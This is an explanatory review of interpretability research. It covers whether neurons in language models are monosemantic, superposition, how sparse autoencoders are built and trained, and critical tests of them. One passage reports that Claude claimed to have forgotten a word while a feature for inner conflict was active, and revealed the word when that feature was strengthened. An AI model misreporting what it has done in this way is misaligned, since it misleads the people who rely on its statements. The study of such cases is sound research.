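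The 2023 and 2026 figures measure different things. The 2023 figure counted explanations that could predict a neuron's activation token by token, with a correlation above 0.7. The 2026 figures count neurons, or poles, that seem to have one main meaning. A neuron can easily pass the second test and fail the first, for example if it responds mainly to ships but the strength of its response varies for reasons nobody understands. Explainers have also improved greatly since GPT-4, so the same neurons would probably score higher on the old test today. The sample of 500 is large enough, with a margin of error of only about four points.

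Poles add another difference. A neuron in a Qwen model has two sets of incoming weights, *g* and *u*, and computes

activation = SiLU(*g* · *x*) × (*u* · *x*)

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones nearly to zero. The second factor can have either sign, so the neuron can be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others. The audit treats these as two poles, so a neuron that was positive for cats and negative for tax law would count as two clean poles, not one mixed neuron. Counting them separately is defensible because the neuron adds opposite vectors in the two cases, but it makes 90% easier to reach.

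Cammarata admits in a footnote that the percentage depends on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single thing. He suggests using it only as a rough guide to how clean a network is.

### The companion paper and the replies

The technical paper promised in the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, appeared on 10 November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides each MLP layer into many small networks (experts) and sends each token to only a few of them. They focused on what a neuron does rather than what makes it fire. For each input, they traced which earlier components drive the neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped similar cases into *modes*. Most neurons had either a single mode or one with a much larger effect than the others.

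They also tested written descriptions of the neurons. Given only a description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy because even a description as loose as "sailing" would rule out most random text. In a harder test, they simulated a neuron by ablating it and replacing its strong activations with values predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

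Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic, and their claims are about strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%. Their section on random directions is worth reading closely, because annotators in a study by Bolukbasi and colleagues found patterns in random directions as often as in BERT's neurons.

Some people at OpenAI called the essay a major moment in scientific history, but interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. Neel Nanda called it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thought the essay defined a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic. The opinion of Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse autoencoders for GPT-4, is available only second-hand. thezvi quotes an observer who lists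 him among the researchers who thought the essay was "fine". thezvi considers the work valuable but the hype excessive.

According to Hindustan Times, Nanda's deeper worry is that explaining part of what a neuron does may leave out something important. For example, a harmless neuron for pointed objects might contribute to something harmful in combination with a neuron for socks.

A test by inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, bears on this worry. The companion paper had kept only the strongest 7.8% of neurons in the chosen experts on each token, and the loss rose by just 2.9%. The new study measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same limit. These are the results for the models without experts:

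| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons (in Gemma 3 it falls from 37.9% to 21.5%), which fits Cammarata's claim that their neurons are narrower, but the number of neurons needed still rises. Even if every neuron had a perfect one-line description, an account of a single prediction by the largest Gemma could run to 286,000 lines. According to the study, the 7.8% leaves out an expert that processes every token, and counting it raises the share to about 18%.

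This is an unreviewed first post from a little-known account, and it tests sparsity but not meaning. A labelling study of the 90% claim is planned.

### What a neuron writes

Another way to judge a neuron is by what it adds to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, part of their work for Anthropic's fellowship program. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, but it adds "John" both times. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

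That is a weaker property than having one meaning, since a neuron could add different concepts on different occasions and still qualify. Their result on facts is more surprising after the failure of *Fact Finding*. Making the model get a fact wrong usually meant changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts, so knowledge can apparently be spread out and still be readable. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), by the same researchers, reports that the vectors neurons add work about as well for steering as vectors from trained methods.

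### Two claims that people confuse

Much of the dispute comes from treating superposition, a claim about directions, as the same thing as polysemanticity, a claim about neurons. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* criticizes researchers and funders for often doing this.

If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. But this can also happen when the layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. The directions are at right angles, so a later layer can still read either feature without interference from the other.

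Neurons with one main meaning don't rule out superposition either. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons all write into a residual stream with 1,600 dimensions. If 70% of them have one main meaning, that is about 215,000 neurons. Unless nearly all of their meanings are close variants of one another, many of their directions must overlap. Cammarata's results therefore count against superposition as the reason neurons look messy, but are weak evidence about whether the residual stream holds more features than dimensions. The toy model's arithmetic still applies to the stream.

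Recent comparisons between neurons and learned features also suggest that single neurons represent some concepts but miss others. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that circuits made of neurons could match equally sparse circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many of the features a transcoder learns are rediscovered single neurons. The remaining features varied between training runs, which is a reason to distrust them, but they included many interpretable concepts that no single neuron represents.

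## Extracting features with sparse autoencoders

The learned features in these comparisons come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and networks derived from them. An SAE approximates each of a language model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers use SAEs to try to recover features stored in superposition.

### The method

1. Choose a place in the model, such as the residual stream after a middle layer. Run the model on a large amount of text and save the activation at every token.
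2. Train an encoder that turns each activation into a longer list of numbers, one for each feature in the dictionary, and a decoder that rebuilds the activation from that list.
3. During training, penalise both the reconstruction error and the total activity of the features, so that most of the numbers are zero on any one token.
4. For each feature, read texts that activate it weakly as well as strongly, and write a label. Test the label by using it to predict new activations, or by changing the feature and watching the output.

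The language model's weights stay fixed throughout, and nobody has to decide in advance which concepts to look for. For an activation *x*, the standard equations are:

*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

*x*′ = *c* + Σ *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢ

loss = |*x* − *x*′|² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ |*d*ᵢ|

Here *f*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i*, *e*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are its encoder weights and bias, *d*ᵢ is its direction, and *c* is a constant vector. The last term is the L1 penalty, and λ sets its weight. It includes the length of *d*ᵢ because training could otherwise lower the penalty without reducing the number of active features, by making every *f*ᵢ tiny and every direction long. Ideally the penalty would count the active features, but a count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the penalty uses their total strength instead.

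Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary has four features, A to D, each with a direction of length 1. Each feature's encoder weights are five times its direction, its bias is −20, and *c* is zero.

| Feature | Direction | Direction · *x* | Times 5, minus 20 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 3 | −5 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| D | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | −20 | 0 |

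Only C is active, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), a perfect reconstruction. But 3 of A plus 4 of B would also give (3, 4). With λ = 1, the losses show why training prefers C:

| Features used | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 3 of A and 4 of B | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 of C | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 4.5 of C | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

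The last row shows a fault called *shrinkage*. The best strength for C is 5 − λ/2, which is always below the true value because making the feature slightly weaker reduces the penalty more than it increases the error.

The preference for C can also be a fault. Suppose A means "French", B means "city" and C means "Paris". Even if the language model built this activation by adding A and B, the SAE would do better with C, as long as the combination was common enough to be worth a dictionary entry. The penalty favours using fewer features, even if the model uses more.

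### The first results in language models

Two teams published results on sparse autoencoders within weeks of each other. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) mainly studies the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models. Its autoencoders use the same directions for the encoder and the decoder, and each took less than an hour to train on one GPU.

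"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" used OpenAI's automated method for explaining neurons to score its features. It compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with the residual stream's own axes, random directions, and directions from two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. SAE features scored much higher in early layers. By layer 4 they were about level with independent component analysis, and in the last layer they had almost no advantage.

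Even in an early layer, many of the scores were low. The first five features in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57, where 1 is a perfect prediction. A few features were very clear. One responded to apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the logit for "s", as in "let's". But the SAE lost a lot of information the model needed. Replacing the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstructions raised the model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, from 25 to 40.

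In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on 8 billion MLP activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they examined one with 4,096 features in detail.

A polysemantic neuron can seem to respond to only one thing in its strongest examples, so the researchers sampled from each unit's whole range of activation. One of them then scored the samples without knowing which came from neurons and which from features. The median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for features, and anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. The difference is large, but it rests on one person's judgement of 162 features and neurons. In a larger automated test, Anthropic's Claude used written explanations to pick out the tokens that a unit makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58%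 for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

The best individual example is a feature for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature, and 98% of those that activated it strongly. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No neuron responded to Arabic script in the same way, and the closest match responded to a mixture of non-English languages. An SAE trained on a second model, which started from different random weights, contained a similar feature, and the two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91.

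Bricken and colleagues also shuffled the language model's weights and trained another SAE on the shuffled model. Many of the new features responded to a single token, and the rest were hard to interpret. The original features therefore reflected something the model had learned, not just patterns in its training text.

They had first tried to build models without superposition by forcing very few neurons to be active at once. The neurons were still polysemantic, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose a text can be in one of four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron detects a single context, the model can assign the correct token a probability of 1 in that context, but must split its probability evenly among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron detects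 two contexts, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even when no directions overlap.

### Why one layer was an easy case

A one-layer model probably has fewer features than a large one, so a small dictionary can cover more of them. Training it for a very long time also takes little compute, and the researchers hoped long training would make its features cleaner. Most importantly, no further layers process what the MLP layer adds, so each feature has a nearly linear effect on the logits, and researchers can read that effect from the weights. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that this made features more likely to be directions and made their results less likely to hold in deeper models. They took some reassurance from the work of Cunningham and colleagues on models with several layers.

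Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions raised the loss 21% as much as removing the layer did, so Bricken and colleagues reported that the features recovered 79% of the layer's contribution. The largest dictionary recovered 94.5%. The researchers warned that the remainder might depend on many rare features, so going from 79% to 100% could require enlarging the dictionary by far more than a quarter.

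The problem setup, the Arabic example and the comparison with neurons are worth reading closely. The studies of DNA, Hebrew and base64 (a way of writing data as text) mostly repeat the Arabic analysis, so skimming them is enough.

### Thirty-four million features in Claude

Seven months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was selling at the time. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model:

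| Dictionary size | Dead features | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 |
| 4 million | 35% | 2 |
| 34 million | 65% | 11 |

A *dead* feature is one that never became active on a sample of 10 million tokens. Excluding dead features, the largest dictionary had only about 12 million. The last column shows *feature splitting*, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

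Many features were more abstract than those in the one-layer model. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was the most active one on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. Another feature activated on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and other errors in code. Raising its value on correct code made Claude produce an error message, and lowering it on faulty code made Claude give the output the code would have produced without the mistake.

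These features didn't come from individual neurons. In a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers.

The dictionaries were still far from complete. Claude could list every London borough, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. The researchers found that a concept usually gets its own feature once it is common enough relative to the number of working features. They estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion working features to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. A combination of other features can still identify a concept that lacks its own. For example, "large city that isn't a capital" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

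Readers can browse the many pages of feature examples, but the code-error experiments, the section on completeness and the limitations are worth reading closely.

### What the bridge did and didn't show

The most famous experiment held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest normal value, and Claude began to claim that it *was* the bridge. This was the basis of Golden Gate Claude, which was available to the public for 24 hours, according to *Timeline of Claude*. When Willison asked it to name a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate" (*Golden Gate Claude*).

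The label was based only on what activates the feature, so the matching replies are evidence that the label is right. But the feature was set to ten times its normal maximum, far above anything the model produces by itself, so the result is weaker evidence of what the feature does at ordinary strength. This was also a single feature, chosen because it was easy to interpret, so the result doesn't show how often steering would work for a random one.

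In a few cases, Templeton and colleagues also compared SAE features with ordinary steering vectors made from the same examples they had used to find each feature. In most of these cases, the vector failed where the feature had worked. But each concept had too few examples to average out the quirks of individual ones. They limited their conclusion to situations with few examples and left open whether the advantage mattered in practice. Later tests examined that question more thoroughly.

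Their stronger arguments for SAEs were that training one once yields millions of directions, so nobody has to build a dataset for each concept, and that it can turn up concepts nobody thought to look for. For example, they told Claude to forget a word, and it claimed to have done so. A feature for inner conflict was active just before that reply, and when they strengthened the feature, Claude revealed the word and said it couldn't forget it.

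### Keeping only the top *k*

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the L1 penalty with a rule from a 2013 paper. Their encoder calculates a value for every feature, keeps the *k* largest and sets the rest to zero:

*f* = TopK(*E*(*x* − *c*)), with loss = |*x* − *x*′|²

*E* is the matrix of encoder weights. In the toy example, the dot products were 3, 4, 5 and 0. With *k* = 1 and encoder weights equal to the directions, the rule keeps the 5 and discards the others, and the reconstruction is exact. Nothing pushes the 5 towards zero, so there is no shrinkage. Researchers can also set the number of active features directly, instead of adjusting λ to get roughly the number they want.

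The OpenAI researchers checked for shrinkage by fixing which features were active on each token and searching for strengths that gave a more accurate reconstruction. In ordinary SAEs these strengths tended to be higher than the originals, while in top-*k* SAEs they were as likely to be lower as higher. Correcting the strengths closed only part of the accuracy gap between the two kinds of SAE, so the top-*k* rule must also have led to a better choice of features or directions.

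Their other main contribution was a way to reduce the number of dead features, which could otherwise make up as much as 90% of a dictionary. They initialized each feature's encoder weights to equal its direction and added a second loss that trains dead features to predict the live features' reconstruction error. Only 7% of features were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens.

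The paper also reports scaling laws, formulas that predict how the error falls as the dictionary grows. For GPT-4 with 32 active features per token, the fitted formula works out to about

error = 1.49 · *n*^(−0.163) + 0.20

where *n* is the number of features and an error of 1 means doing no better than always predicting the average activation. Going from 1 million to 16 million features lowers the error from about 0.36 to 0.30. No dictionary of any size would get below 0.20 at this sparsity, if the formula holds that far. Gao and colleagues suggest that part of each activation may be noise or may have some structure that a sparse sum of directions can't capture. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

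A dictionary with unlimited features could reconstruct every activation perfectly without explaining anything, by assigning each possible activation its own feature. Gao and colleagues therefore introduced tests beyond reconstruction error, such as whether single features matched any of 61 known properties and whether removing a feature affected only a few output tokens. Larger dictionaries generally did better on these tests too.

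One of their results should change how people read the older percentages. When they ran GPT-4 on their SAE's reconstructions, the usual measure, which compares the damage with setting the activations to zero, gave a score of 98.2%. But the model's loss was now as high as that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's computing power. Zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that almost any reconstruction looks good beside it. (The 79% in *Towards Monosemanticity* is less misleading, since it comes from removing one MLP layer and leaves the rest of the stream alone.)

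Gao and colleagues admit that many randomly sampled activations of their GPT-4 features still didn't fit a single meaning. The sections on the top-*k* rule and evaluation deserve the most attention. The scaling laws matter mainly to people who plan to train a large SAE.

### Variants and the faults they repair

A standard SAE uses one calculation to determine both whether a feature is active and how strong it is. In the toy encoder, the bias of −20 silences A and B, but it also distorts C. If the activation doubles to (6, 8), C should rise from 5 to 10, but the encoder returns 30. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues introduced *Gated* SAEs in 2024, which separate these two steps. One part of the encoder selects the active features and another estimates their strengths, so the penalty that keeps features silent doesn't have to weaken the active ones.

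*JumpReLU* SAEs solve the same problem more simply. Each feature has a threshold. Values below it become zero and values above it stay unchanged, so a threshold of 4.5 would keep C at 5 and remove the 3 and the 4. The threshold is hard to learn because a tiny change to it usually has no effect and occasionally has a sudden one. Training therefore has to use an approximate gradient.

One drawback of the top-*k* rule is that it gives a full stop as many active features as a complicated technical term. *BatchTopK* SAEs instead keep the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens. The average number of active features per token stays fixed, but individual tokens can have more or fewer.

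*Matryoshka* SAEs address the tendency of SAEs to use one specific feature in place of several general ones. In a large dictionary, this tendency can leave gaps in the general features. For example, a feature for words that start with S might not activate on "short" because a more specific feature for "short" already includes that information. Researchers call this *feature absorption*. It makes labels unreliable because the general feature has exceptions that its label doesn't mention.

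The name comes from Russian nesting dolls. Training requires the first few features to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. Suppose A and B form the first group in the toy example. The loss now adds the error from those two alone:

| Features used | Error from A and B alone | Error from all four | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
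| 5 of C | 25 | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| 3 of A and 4 of B | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Training now favors the general features, but this requires two active features instead of one. This helps only if the early groups learn the general concepts that the language model uses.

Researchers are still proposing fixes for sparse autoencoders, including the training method in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026). *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) critically surveys the literature.

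### What to download, and when to train

Training SAEs for every layer of a modern model is too expensive for most researchers. In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models. Making them took over a fifth as much computing power as training GPT-3. They are still available on Google's *Gemma Scope* page.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, December 2025), the successor to *Gemma Scope*, describes JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The release also includes transcoders, which imitate an MLP layer's computation instead of just reconstructing activations. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page, the new SAEs use Matryoshka training, which helps them find more useful concepts. Each SAE for a base model also has a version fine-tuned for the chat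 model, which is useful for studying refusals and other chatbot behaviour.

Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* also mentions that the team has made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, which fits Nanda's advice to use them as a tool.

The easiest way to start is in a browser. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) demo covers safety-related features in the largest Gemma 3 chat model, but Neuronpedia recommends that beginners try the older "Exploring Gemma Scope" first. The next step is to download an SAE for a middle layer of one of the smaller Gemma 3 models. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* download page explains how to load such an SAE for the 4-billion-parameter chat model with SAELens, a Python library. Before interpreting any features, it's worth running the model on the SAE's reconstructions to see how much worse the model's predictions get. It also helps to read some examples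 that activate each feature weakly, since the strongest ones almost always look cleaner.

Training an SAE makes sense as an exercise, or when nobody has released one for the model being studied. Pythia-70M is a good choice because its residual stream has only 512 dimensions. Cunningham and colleagues trained their SAEs on 5 to 50 million activations. A first attempt could use a few thousand features and the top-*k* rule with *k* = 32, with each feature's encoder weights initialized to its decoder direction, as Gao and colleagues did. If many features end up dead, the first thing to add is the auxiliary loss from the same paper. Retraining from a different random seed takes little compute, and comparing the two runs helps show which features depend on the seed.

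## How sparse autoencoders fared in tests

An SAE feature with a clear label can still be useless for practical tasks, or be a product of the SAE's training that doesn't match anything the language model uses. Few papers tested for either problem against strong alternatives before 2025, but many have since, and SAEs have mostly done worse than their supporters hoped.

### Do SAE features make better probes?

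If an SAE has already separated a model's concepts, a probe that reads its features should need fewer examples and be harder to mislead. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a named athlete plays basketball. For each task, they did the following:

1. Run Gemma 2 9B on the texts and save the activation at the last token.
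2. Pass the activations through a Gemma Scope SAE and keep the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differs most between "yes" and "no" examples.
3. Fit a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to those features.
4. Train five ordinary kinds of classifier, including logistic regression, on the original activations for comparison.

They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

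Anyone who tries enough SAEs will find one that beats the baseline on the test data by luck. To avoid this, the researchers used separate validation data to pick the best method for each task, and checked whether including SAE probes among the options improved test scores. With plenty of training data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes didn't help on average with very few examples or unbalanced classes either. When the labels were noisy or the test texts differed from the training texts, validation data would have been misleading, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe usually did worse.

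A feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Its label was accurate for English but didn't show that the feature was limited to that language.

Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest value across all the tokens in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, SAE probes beat last-token baselines on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. The rate fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also use the whole text, through a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, so much of the apparent advantage had come from limiting the baselines to the last token.

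Steering gave a similar result in *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which compared SAE features with simpler methods. According to the summary in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), steering with SAE features did worse than both prompting and difference-in-means, which steers with the difference between average activations on texts with and without a concept. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* reported another disappointing result, on detecting harmful intent.

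Some results are positive. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a study in which, when labelled data was scarce, ablating SAE features worked better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text). They point out that such studies each examine a single case, and that their baselines vary in quality.

The explanation of the validation procedure and the section on why the earlier advantage disappeared are worth reading closely. The results for individual datasets are for reference.

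### Discovering concepts instead of detecting them

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) state the main reply to these results in their title, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Someone with labelled examples of a concept can fit a probe to the whole activation. An SAE probe uses only a few features from an imperfect reconstruction, and the SAE wasn't trained for the task, so it would be surprising if the SAE probe won often. But probes can't be used to discover concepts that nobody thought to label.

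The probing study contains two examples of discovery. In one, an SAE feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, but its output often didn't match the labels in CoLA, a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Many of the disputed sentences were in fact ungrammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the result differed from the original label for 25% of them. On the mislabelled sentences, the single feature was considerably more accurate than a logistic regression trained on the original labels.

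The other example came from a dataset of human and AI-written text. A feature that mainly responded to full stops could separate the two with an AUC of 0.82. The AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space, so a probe could do well without learning anything about how AI writes.

Kantamneni and colleagues later found that logistic regression could reveal both problems, and they count this against SAEs. That seems a little harsh, since showing that a baseline could have made a discovery is easier once someone knows what to look for. But the two examples also don't show how often an odd-looking feature leads nowhere. A fair test would give similar teams the same unexplained model or dataset, with SAEs for only some of them. (The audits of models with hidden objectives, covered with the safety papers, come closer to this.)

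### Splitting and absorption

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues argued that the concepts an SAE finds depend on how it was trained, which would make SAEs less useful for discovery. Features change with the size of the dictionary. For example, the single San Francisco feature in Claude became 11 in a larger dictionary. A second SAE, trained on the first one's feature directions, can also break those features into parts. So a larger dictionary can split existing features as well as add missing ones, and no size is obviously the right one.

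Feature absorption, which leaves hidden exceptions in general features, is a more serious problem. *A Is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied it with features for first letters. Suppose a model represents "starts with L" along (1, 0) and "lion" along (0, 1). The token "lamp" has the activation (1, 0), and "lion" has (1, 1) because both properties apply. Two dictionaries can reconstruct these activations perfectly:

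| | Separate features | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of "starts with L" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Direction of "lion" | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Active on "lamp" | "Starts with L" at 1 | "Starts with L" at 1 |
| Active on "lion" | Both, at 1 each | "Lion" only, at 1.41 |
| Sparsity penalty on "lion" | 2 | 1.41 |

Training pushes the autoencoder toward the dictionary with absorption because its penalty is lower, although the model in this example used the one without absorption. The encoder can implement absorption by giving "starts with L" the weights (1, −1), which produce 1 on "lamp" and 0 on "lion", so the feature now means "starts with L, except for lion".

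Because of absorption, a researcher who monitors the "starts with L" feature will miss "lion", and one who ablates the "lion" feature will also erase the information that the word starts with L. The examples that activate "starts with L" most strongly won't reveal the problem, because they all start with L. The standard reply is that particular training methods are at fault, since Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but a researcher using a downloaded SAE still has to check for it.

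### A different seed, a different dictionary

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed that sets an SAE's starting weights. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on an MLP layer in Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. An algorithm then paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other so that the total similarity was as high as possible. They did this separately for encoder and decoder directions, and called a feature *shared* if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two directions scaled to length 1.)

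Paulo and Belrose found that only 42% of features were shared between SAEs from separate training runs. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Some of these features had excellent labels, so a single training run probably misses many interpretable features. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Older SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than top-*k* ones. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE should be treated as a useful way to divide up the activation space rather than as a list of the features the model truly uses.

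According to Google DeepMind, every SAE in the original Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Similar features in its neighbouring layers are therefore weaker evidence than they look.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly defend SAEs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 top-*k* SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. Most features came back in nearly every run, a smaller group came back in almost none, and the average rate was about 75%. The unstable features were active less often, and removing them harmed the reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for their lower activity. Their labels were also more superficial, with 39% mentioning a substring compared with 11% for stable features.

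They suggest that many unstable features are different ways of dividing the same region. For example, a concept like the days of the week can be stored as a circle in a plane. One SAE might cover that plane with directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each direction is then 60° from its nearest counterpart, a cosine similarity of 0.5. The SAEs therefore share no features under the 0.7 rule, although both describe the same plane.

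The real regions are much less tidy than this. By one measure, the unstable features filled about 60% of the available dimensions, and finding such a large region twice is less impressive than finding the same plane twice. GPT-2 is also small, and its dictionaries had half as many features as those for Pythia. The results make seed dependence less worrying for the most important features, but they don't justify trusting an individual feature that appears with only one seed.

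The amount of training data matters too. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. In Gemma 2 2B, a BatchTopK SAE's reconstructions were nearly as good as the reference after 25 million tokens. These are the shares of features that matched the reference under the same strict rule:

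| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU with L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

An SAE's reconstructions of activations can therefore be good long before its individual features settle. The reference is only one SAE, so a perfect match isn't a realistic target. Looser matching would also be misleading, because one pair with a middling similarity had the labels "medical topics" and "mathematical expressions, code snippets".

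### Random networks and random directions

Bricken and colleagues had found that features from a one-layer model with shuffled weights were much less interpretable than those from the original model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried a similar control on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and had a language model label 100 features from each. To score a label, they gave a language model passages with some tokens marked and had it use the label to judge whether those were the tokens where the feature was active.

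Features from trained and randomised models often got similar scores, especially in the larger models. Scores fell to about chance only in a control that gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared. So a high average score doesn't show that an SAE has found something the language model learned.

The features could still be real. Even a random network gives each word a consistent vector and passes it along, so a feature for the word "the" can accurately describe that network. Heap and colleagues found a measure that did distinguish trained models from randomised ones. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while features in the randomised models stayed tied to one or a few. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the new title makes clearer that the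 problem is with the scores. The plots comparing the models across layers contain most of what a reader needs.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues randomised part of the SAE and left the language model unchanged. In one version, every feature kept its random starting direction throughout training. In another, directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. The second version came close to ordinary SAEs. It explained 79% of the variance and scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 85% and 0.90 for ordinary SAEs.

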